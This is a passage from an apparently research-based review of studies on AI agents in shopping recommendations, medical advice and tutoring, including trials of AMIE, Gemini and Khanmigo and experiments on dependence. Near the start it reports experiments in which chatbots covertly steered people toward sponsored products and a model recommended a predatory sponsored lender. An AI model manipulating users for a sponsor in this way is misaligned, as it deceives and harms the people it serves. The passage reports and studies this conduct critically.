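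*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that one short request from the user, about thirty tokens long, removed the effect on all of them, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. That exception matters because Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71 percent of the time when the lender was a sponsor. The remedy also suits someone comparing flights in a chat better than someone who has told an agent to book one.

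In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how people respond to promotion, using 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so somebody who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column shows how many of the books participants named were actually sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing.

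| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Compared with search, the chat format alone made little difference, but instructing the chatbots to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The share was slightly lower when sponsored books were labeled, but that difference could be chance. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on disclosure. The chatbots persuaded people partly by adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't correct that.

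It is less clear that anyone was worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people who had faced a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Once they learned which books had been sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep them. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from popular titles, so they were probably about as good as the rest. A clinic that has to pay for patients may not be as good as its rivals, and a patient can't judge it from a blurb. The experiment also covered only one cheap purchase in one session. People might grow suspicious of an agent they use for months, or come to trust it more.

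A provider could steer its users like this without meaning to, because companies usually test a recommendation by whether people buy. *TourMart* (2026), which deals with travel agents, points out that in such a test, a message that pushes a traveller towards a worse trip with a higher commission can look the same as one that finds a better trip. To tell them apart, the company would have to record what the traveller wanted and compare it with what they got.

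## Studies with patients and the public: does the agent improve health decisions?

Researchers have to study people to find out what patients tell an AI system and what they do with its answer, because tests on written cases don't show either.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did so with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with illnesses from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider. One scenario involved anaemia, which the woman with low haemoglobin has.

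The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

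When the models got the full text of a scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in just under half of cases.

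The level of care matters more in practice, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still sees a doctor. People chose the level of care no better or worse with a chatbot than without one, and most of their answers were wrong either way. People in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the model mentioned, which makes it possible to check whether its correct suggestions appeared in the person's final answer.

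| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model talks with a person | 66–73% |
| Person gives a final answer | at most 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Several people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, and got narrow answers.

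The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned the right condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39 percent were correct. So people dropped about 40 percent of the conditions but were hardly any better than chance at choosing which ones. This is understandable, because people who can reliably pick the right diagnosis from a list have less need of a chatbot.

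Standard tests predicted little about how well people would do with a model's help. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about a scenario's subject, while people who used it for that scenario scored below 20 percent. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, also predicted people's results poorly. They named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time and struggled with different scenarios than people did.

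Researchers still use simulated patients, which are cheap and can't come to harm. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of emergency triage tools from November, used GPT-5.2 to run a triage tool, play the patient and, alongside human raters, score the results. When the same model generates both the questions and the patient's answers, the answers may show fewer misunderstandings than a frightened person's would.

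Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models on written cases, but without human users, so their results apply only to the first row of the table. Updating the other two rows would require a new experiment with people.

The first drop has probably shrunk. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5 Instant asked for missing context more often than physicians did, and an agent connected to medical records starts with facts that its user might forget. The second drop depends on people as well as models. A newer model might help by giving one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, but Bean and colleagues think better models may only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

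The experiment could also exaggerate the problem, because participants were paid £2.25 to describe symptoms they had read about rather than felt. Real patients know where it hurts and have more reason to read the answer carefully. But they may also be frightened, and the doctors deliberately chose common conditions with symptoms that are easy to describe, so the experiment could instead understate the problem.

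### A chatbot that asks the questions

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to ask patients about their symptoms as doctors do, since patients can't be expected to know which ones matter. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025.

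The patients already had an urgent care appointment and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. It kept a running summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and used these to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarised the case and invited corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the conversation and a summary before the visit.

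A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if somebody seemed at risk of immediate harm, if the AI was causing the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient wanted to stop. Nobody stopped any of the 100 completed chats for these reasons. Physicians spoke up in three chats, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

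A hundred chats are too few to show that dangerous ones are rare. Even if 3 percent of all such chats needed to be stopped, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. Two of the three remarks also concerned emergencies, and someone using a personal agent at home has no physician on the line to make such remarks.

AMIE's interviewing is the more impressive result. Doctors reviewed the 98 chats of patients who went on to see a clinician, and judged the medication history inadequate in one, the past medical history in two and the family history in four. These findings suggest that a system can avoid much of the first drop in Bean and colleagues' experiment by leading the interview. The woman with low haemoglobin also needs her agent to lead, because a question about painkillers is the most likely way for it to learn about the ibuprofen.

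The results on diagnosis are harder to interpret. Three doctors read each patient's chart eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, with it in the top three in 75 percent and first in 56 percent. But the clinicians who had diagnosed the patients had received AMIE's list. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the clinician's diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases. Those cases may have been easier, or AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses used to measure its accuracy.

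Brodeur and colleagues also asked doctors to compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without telling them which was which. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and in most cases had AMIE's notes to read. No patient followed AMIE's plans, which went into a research file.

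Every patient in the study used AMIE, so the study can't show whether the agent improves health decisions. Among clinicians who had read the notes and answered a survey, 75 percent found them helpful in preparing for the visit, and 57 percent thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. To find out whether those changes were for the better, researchers would need a comparison group of similar patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first, and perhaps another group who filled in a good questionnaire. They could then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests, return visits and recovery.

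The patients' opinion of AI rose after the chat, but this finding has the same weakness. They answered that survey after the supervising physician had dealt with their concerns and corrected any errors, which may explain some of the rise.

The study's patients were also an unusual group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a chat. Participants had to have English as their primary language, use the clinic's online portal, own a device other than a phone and have a single main complaint that wasn't an emergency. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health. About half the participants were under 50, whereas patients over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. The supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. These patients might gain most from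 a careful history, but the study provides the least evidence about them.

### Studies with a comparison group

The wider research looks very encouraging at first. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found 22 studies of conversational or adaptive AI, mostly used to help patients manage an illness or keep to a treatment. Nineteen reported a positive effect and two were neutral.

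This is a suspiciously good record. Disappointing studies are less likely to be published, and a count of positive results doesn't show how large the benefits were. The two neutral results, from Pelle and colleagues and Mathioudakis and colleagues, aren't necessarily failures. A chatbot that does no better than a leaflet adds little, but one that does as well as a human coach could be very useful where there are no coaches.

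The job closest to the woman's errand is getting a patient from a family doctor to a specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot for this purpose in a randomised trial. Brodeur and colleagues reviewed earlier research on chatbots that take a patient's history before a specialist appointment, and report that consultations were more efficient and care felt better coordinated. But a patient can have an efficient consultation with the wrong specialist, so trials also need to check whether patients reach the right treatment sooner.

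For chronic illness, there is better evidence that chatbots improve habits than that they improve health. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* cites a 2023 analysis that combined 19 trials with 3,567 people and found that chatbots improved exercise, diet and sleep by 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But a broader survey of 50 studies found that relatively few had measured blood pressure, cholesterol, or heart attacks and similar events. It is therefore unclear whether changes such as walking more for three months lead to fewer heart attacks.

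The same review describes a more concrete success with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. A patient's relatives need a test, but somebody has to tell them. Chatbots that helped families communicate markedly increased the number of relatives who got tested. An agent is well suited to this work because the medical advice is already settled and the difficulty is getting a message to the right people.

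These results shouldn't be credited to the latest models, because much of the research on health chatbots predates them. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) observed that evidence was still lacking on how well chatbots built on language models work in practice. Their randomised trial at a hospital in China compared such a chatbot with traditional health education, but they designed it as a first test of feasibility.

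Some of the earliest trials were in mental health. The review of 22 studies includes one of 70 people in which the chatbot Woebot reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks, and one of 75 people with similar results for the chatbot Tess. Both chatbots are older than today's language models, and two weeks is a short time to study depression, which often returns.

Newer systems talk far more freely, which could make them both more helpful and more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that tests of leading models found substantial gaps in consistency and safety, particularly in conversations of several turns. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of a chatbot called Clare for four and eight weeks. The study had no comparison group, which matters because most people look for help when they feel worst, so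 many would feel somewhat better two months later without the app.

Researchers study harms much less than benefits. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies on the safety of tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, and all four tested systems that used fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that people say they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, but researchers mostly record what people intend to do, and rarely whether they then go to the doctor.

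The good safety record of chatbots in real clinics is also partly due to close supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe several examples. At the French company Alan, a physician must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored all its responses and contacted patients when one was inappropriate. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand patients over to nurses. A low rate of harm under these conditions is encouraging for hospitals that can afford the staff, but it is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that people use on their phones without such supervision.

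### A 28 percent fall in emergency visits

Companies often publish results long before anyone runs a trial. Tom Health announced on 16 November that the American company Lumeris had launched it as a new business (Tom Health, 2026). Its AI keeps in touch with patients between appointments. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Tom Health Cuts ER Trips by 28%* (2026) reports the company's claims that emergency visits fell by 28 percent, medication adherence was 94 percent, and annual wellness visits rose by 56 percent.

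The 28 percent fall in visits doesn't establish the headline's claim that Tom Health cut them. If the company compared patients with their own past, much of the fall could have happened without any AI. Suppose it chose 100 patients because they had made 200 emergency visits between them last year. Some of them had an unusually bad year and will have a better one next. If they would have made 150 visits without the AI and made 144 with it, the total has fallen by 28 percent, but the AI prevented only six visits, or 4 percent of the 150.

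A drop from 200 to 150 without help is plausible. In one study of a care programme, emergency visits in the comparison group fell by 25 percent from one year to the next.

A short comparison can also mislead. Emergency departments are busier in some seasons than in others, so a spring with the AI will look better than the winter before it even if the AI has no effect. Researchers would also learn little in a few months about whether patients keep answering. Ehud Reiter warns that people tend to drop digital health tools, which is a particular concern for one meant to be used for years.

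Tom calls and texts patients, and those who answer may be better organised, less ill or less lonely than those who hang up. If the company counted only the people who kept responding, its result would overstate the product's benefit. A fair count includes everyone who was offered the service.

Even a real fall in emergency visits could be bad news, because the number also drops when a man with a worsening asthma attack stays at home. The company would need to show that hospital admissions and deaths didn't rise. It would also need to give a starting level for the 94 percent medication figure, which would be unremarkable if patients had been at 93 percent before. Its meaning also depends on whether it counts pills that patients took or only prescriptions they collected.

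The claim could still be true, since regular calls could plausibly catch a problem early. Lumeris could test this fairly cheaply. Because it can't start with every patient at once, it could choose by lottery which clinics get Tom first and compare their patients with those at the clinics still waiting.

### From advice to action

These studies support fairly modest expectations of medical advice from AI, and they do not settle whether a current model helps people choose the right level of care when they use it on their own.

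There is much less evidence about agents that act for patients. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment only gave advice, and AMIE's patients already had appointments. Lumeris says Tom follows up after a hospital stay, talks to patients about their medicines and helps schedule appointments. This is closer to what a personal agent would do, but the 28 percent figure doesn't separate the effect of booking appointments from the effect of friendly calls.

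Parduhn (2026) reported in *AI is coming for primary care* that an executive at a November conference spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". The smart ring maker Oura had just announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company.

Letting an agent act could solve part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. If the agent correctly decides that the woman needs a gastroenterologist and books one, she doesn't have to pick the right idea from a list of three. But the same finding weakens the usual safeguard of asking for her approval. People in the experiment were barely better than chance at telling a model's correct suggestions from its wrong ones, and approving a booking takes much the same judgement. She would probably notice if she couldn't afford the deposit, but probably not if the appointment was two months too late.

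A trial of such an agent could begin with patients like her. Researchers could randomly assign people with an abnormal blood test to an agent that books and follows up, an agent that only advises, or their usual care. They would count how many in each group had the right examination within a few weeks. They would also need to count duplicate bookings, refills of medicines that a doctor had stopped, referrals to the wrong specialist and urgent cases that the agent treated as routine. Comparing the two kinds of agent would show whether booking and following up helps patients more than advice alone, and how many more mistakes it causes.

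## Trials with learners: when does an AI tutor teach?

Teaching is easier to test than medical advice because researchers can give every learner the same exam and compare the scores. Even so, the results of AI tutor trials range from large gains to losses, and the most optimistic promises rely on a very favourable reading of one trial.

### The "twice as much" claim

In her July 2025 essay for OpenAI, Simo wrote that people learn twice as much with AI tutors as with human ones, and that the advantage over traditional classrooms is even bigger. She did not name a study, but the likely source is *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, a 2024 preprint by the Harvard physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues. They wrote in the abstract that students learned "more than twice as much in less time" with an AI tutor. In the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, they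 changed this to "significantly more".

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* covered 194 students in one physics course and only two lessons. Each student had one lesson in class and the other with the AI tutor, and took a test straight afterwards.

The trial doesn't support Simo's claim about human tutors, because no human tutors took part. It compared the AI with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems together and a lecturer gives feedback. This is a demanding comparison, but a lecturer with a full room can't give each student as much attention as a tutor can. The trial also had no traditional lecture class, and it couldn't show whether students still knew the physics a month later.

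The AI tutor also relied heavily on a human teacher's work. According to KQED, students worked through the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the AI the feedback notes he had planned to use himself. He said he didn't mean to suggest that AI should replace professors.

Studies that compare AI tutors with human tutors have found roughly equal results. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils did at least as well when Google's model drafted the tutor's messages as when a human tutor worked alone, but an expert checked every draft before sending it. Equal results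 would still be good news, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year.

### Three trials from 2026

In June, Google DeepMind announced the most encouraging result in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). According to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions, in half of their lessons. The teacher set the aims, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

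Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, only 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils in the panel have results from both tests. The missing results could distort the estimate if they belong to weaker pupils more often in one group than in the other.

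Google's researchers equate the gain in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Such conversions depend heavily on how much pupils usually learn in a year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona study whose sponsor equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal seven months.

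*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils were below grade level in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, where an AI tutor called Khanmigo was one click away. Over a school year, they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than pupils in the other grades. Earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

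Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on a higher figure from the same trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated gain for a pupil who stayed in the programme for a full year. It is reasonable for a school that wants to know what the whole programme can do, but it doesn't separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the exercises.

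*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports the third trial, which Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's own study assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and drew on each course's materials. In courses taught by instructors from both groups, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

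| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | About 2,500 pupils in 18 schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 term |
| Typical use | About 15 hours in total | 30 minutes of practice and fewer than 2 chats a week | About 15% ever used it |
| Who decided on use | Teacher | Teacher for practice, pupil for the AI tutor | Student |
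| Direct answers | Rarely | Withheld | Given by default |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 in matching courses |

### Why the results differ

Low use largely explains why Khanmigo added so little. In the second year, 96 percent of pupils used it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. They also wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should help most.

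About one in seven of the pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote.

However, low use can't explain a loss, an objection Bartanen (2026) raises to the Maryland trial in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it for a single session. If the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations came from that 15 percent, their grades must have fallen by 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, in many cases after one session. A fall that large would take a student from the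 middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3 percent.

So either something other than using the assistant lowered the grades, or the drop was partly chance. Instructors with the assistant may have taught differently, or its presence may have encouraged students to use other chatbots. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also shift the average if instructors graded their own students. Participation in online activities fell too, by 0.90 standard deviations, but that measure depends on which quizzes and discussions each instructor chose to set.

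Liu and colleagues say that readers must consider the wider use of AI at the university. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study." In October the university was still holding off on offering the assistant more widely. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning and fairly good evidence that most students won't use one just because it is available.

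Teachers can increase how much pupils use an AI tutor by making it part of the lesson. In Sierra Leone, where Gemini was part of the lesson, 69 percent of pupils in the chosen classes spent at least 12 hours with it. In Tennessee, teachers required pupils to practise but left conversations with Khanmigo optional, and the pupils practised much more than they talked to it. In Maryland, students could ignore the assistant altogether. Whether teachers required use matches the amount of use better than any other difference between the trials.

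*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also suggests that the instructor's role matters. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students' exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to comparison classes. Most of the exams were on paper and supervised, so they measure learning better than course grades, which may include work that students did with a chatbot's help.

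But a teacher's plan might also work without AI. The Gemini classes in Sierra Leone got pair work, a class discussion and shared devices, any of which could have helped. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training does not explain the difference. In India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and credit supervised support with large gains (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). To find out how much Gemini contributed, Google would need a third group of classes that followed the same lesson plan with worksheets instead.

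The results also depend on what pupils would have had otherwise. Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, so an ordinary lesson there may leave a lot of room for improvement. In Tennessee, comparison pupils worked with a teacher in groups of roughly four to eight, and 14 of the 18 schools also gave them other practice software.

This could help explain why an hour with Gemini in Sierra Leone raised scores by about 0.016 standard deviations, compared with about 0.007 for an hour on Khan Academy in Tennessee. Both estimates are imprecise, and they come from different tests. In Maryland, students in both groups could use ChatGPT on their own, so another chatbot would probably make little difference.

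Another experiment in the same Tennessee district deals with the comparison problem by using the same practice software with and without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) involved more than 6,000 pupils, and those with AI help got through fewer questions. In a test a week later, Oreopoulos and colleagues found the most promising results among pupils who had AI help and also had to master one kind of question before moving on, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

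The remaining difference is whether the tool gives answers. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2 percent of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76 percent. Maryland's assistant gave answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. Nearly three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

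Seeing answers probably didn't cause the loss in Maryland, because too few students saw any. Khanmigo also shows that withholding answers isn't enough to get pupils to think aloud.

Easy access to help does not always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested an AI tutor with 334 university students preparing for an exam. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own.

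In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates an ordinary AI system to use while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. The students' scores on a test taken without AI rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later.

### Delegating a task and learning to do it

Giving pupils answers can harm their learning when it replaces practice they need. In an experiment published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues let pupils at a Turkish high school use GPT-4 while they practised maths. In Oreopoulos and Low's summary, pupils with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse than other pupils on a later exam without the model. A version that gave only tutor-like guidance avoided this harm. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the risk remains because newer models are even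 better at doing homework.

The practice scores and the exam scores measure different things. Delegating a task succeeds if the task gets done well, whether or not the person could have done it, while learning means the person can do more afterwards without help. Suppose a pupil can solve five out of ten equations alone, nine with an agent, and five again a week later without it. The agent helped solve the equations but did not teach the pupil to solve more of them alone.

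People don't need to learn how to do most of what a personal agent does for them. The woman with low haemoglobin wants an appointment, and has no reason to get better at filling in a clinic's forms. But she would benefit from learning enough about her blood test to recognise that a three-month wait could be dangerous, because the agent will ask her to approve what it books. She could sensibly use the same agent to book the appointment and to learn about her result. Outside school, people may also lose skills that they stop using, or give up sooner when they have to work without help.

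An agent can't always tell from a request which kind of help its user needs. A pupil who types "solve this" may want to check a finished answer or avoid the work. An agent that only carries out instructions will solve the problem either way. A tutor sometimes has to refuse to give the answer, which infuriates some pupils. One in Tennessee told Khanmigo to just give the answer, saying the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

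A pupil who switches on a tutoring mode has asked for such refusals in advance, just as someone who hires a personal trainer has asked to be pushed. The refusals therefore need not conflict with Lange's account of fiduciary duties, in which a provider may not impose its own idea of what is good for users. It is less clear what the agent should do when a school or parent switches the mode on and the pupil wants it off. The adults have a good argument, at least for younger children, because the pupils will sit an exam at the end of term.

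Providers also have a commercial reason to build tutors that give quick answers, even if pupils learn less. Pupils who get quick answers and high homework marks may be happier with the product than those who have to struggle, and neither group can easily tell what they would have learned otherwise. To find out whether its agent teaches, a provider would have to test how well users do without it, as Bastani and colleagues did.

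### Who gains

Simo predicted that once everyone has a personal tutor on every topic, AI "will close the gap" between people with the resources to learn and people without. The trial in Sierra Leone suggests the opposite, at least within a classroom, because the Gemini lessons helped pupils more if they started ahead. Each standard deviation by which a pupil was ahead increased the benefit by 0.195 standard deviations. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average therefore gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil equally far below gained about 0.06, so the gap between them grew by 0.39.

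In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's researchers observe that new educational technology often widens gaps, and they don't expect more accurate or more personalised AI alone to fix this. They suspect the main barriers are motivation, reading and familiarity with computers. Teachers in focus groups reported that some pupils struggled with both reading and the technology.

The same lessons might still narrow the gap between countries. If AI helps most where qualified teachers are scarce, an average pupil in Port Loko District could catch up a little with pupils in other countries while falling further behind the best pupil in the same class. Simo's prediction doesn't specify whether it is about the gap between countries or the gap within a class.

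The other two trials provide less evidence about who gains. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, though their estimates rule out only large ones. In Maryland, the estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to university, which would be worrying if the estimate of the drop were more reliable.

The pupils' behaviour in Tennessee may be more informative. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants to use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way." Pupils need some idea of what they haven't understood before they can ask a useful question, so a tutor that waits for questions tends to favour those who need it less. AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, avoided a similar problem with patients by leading the interview.

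Some newer tutors also choose what students work on next. The Hechinger Report describes a system by Chung and colleagues that analyses how each programming student works and chooses the next problem to suit them. Students practised longer with it.

Speaking with an AI tutor could help pupils who struggle to read and type. In the Arizona study that Barshay describes, a website called Goblins let pupils talk to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages. It seemed to reach pupils still learning English and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, and these pupils did better in maths. But pupils were not randomly assigned to practise more, so those who did may have been keener already.

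A personal agent at home is more like Khanmigo than the lessons in Sierra Leone, because no teacher plans the session or makes sure it happens. Some parents will do this. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which advantaged families took up optional educational resources more than other families. A free tutor for everybody could therefore give the most help to children who already have an adult helping them with homework.

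Schools can counteract this by choosing who gets the help. Tennessee's programme was only for pupils who were behind, and the licence cost about $15 per pupil per year. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations is small, but if only the pupils who are behind receive it, they move slightly closer to their classmates. Intensive human tutoring produces gains several times as large, 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year, but few schools can pay for it.

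## Experiments and conversation records: do people come to depend on the agent?

A pupil who practises with a chatbot that gives answers may do worse in an exam without it. Adults who use a personal agent for years run a similar risk, and "dependence" can mean at least four things. They may lose a skill, such as spotting an error in a hospital bill. They may keep the skill but give up sooner when they have to use it alone. They may become emotionally attached to the agent and feel distressed without it. Or they may want to stop using the agent but be unable to take its memory and connections with them, which economists call lock-in.

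A person can have any of these problems without the others. The woman with low haemoglobin might feel nothing for her agent and still find it hard to replace, because no other agent has a record of which clinics she has tried and what her insurer refused to pay for.

Each kind of dependence needs its own measure. For skill, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made if they had never had it. Researchers can measure persistence by counting the problems people skip or timing how long they keep trying. They can measure emotional reliance by asking people how they feel when a conversation ends, or by seeing what they will give up for another conversation.

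A provider could measure lock-in by how much it can raise prices before users leave. Suppose users would leave over a rise of $3 a month if they could transfer everything with one click, but would stay until the rise reached $15 if they had to start again. Lock-in would then be worth up to $12 a month per user to the provider. The main experiments so far cover skill, persistence and emotional reliance, but not lock-in.

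### Working without help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments of about 15 minutes each with adults they recruited online. Some people worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

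| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved after losing AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without ever having AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped after losing AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped without ever having AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

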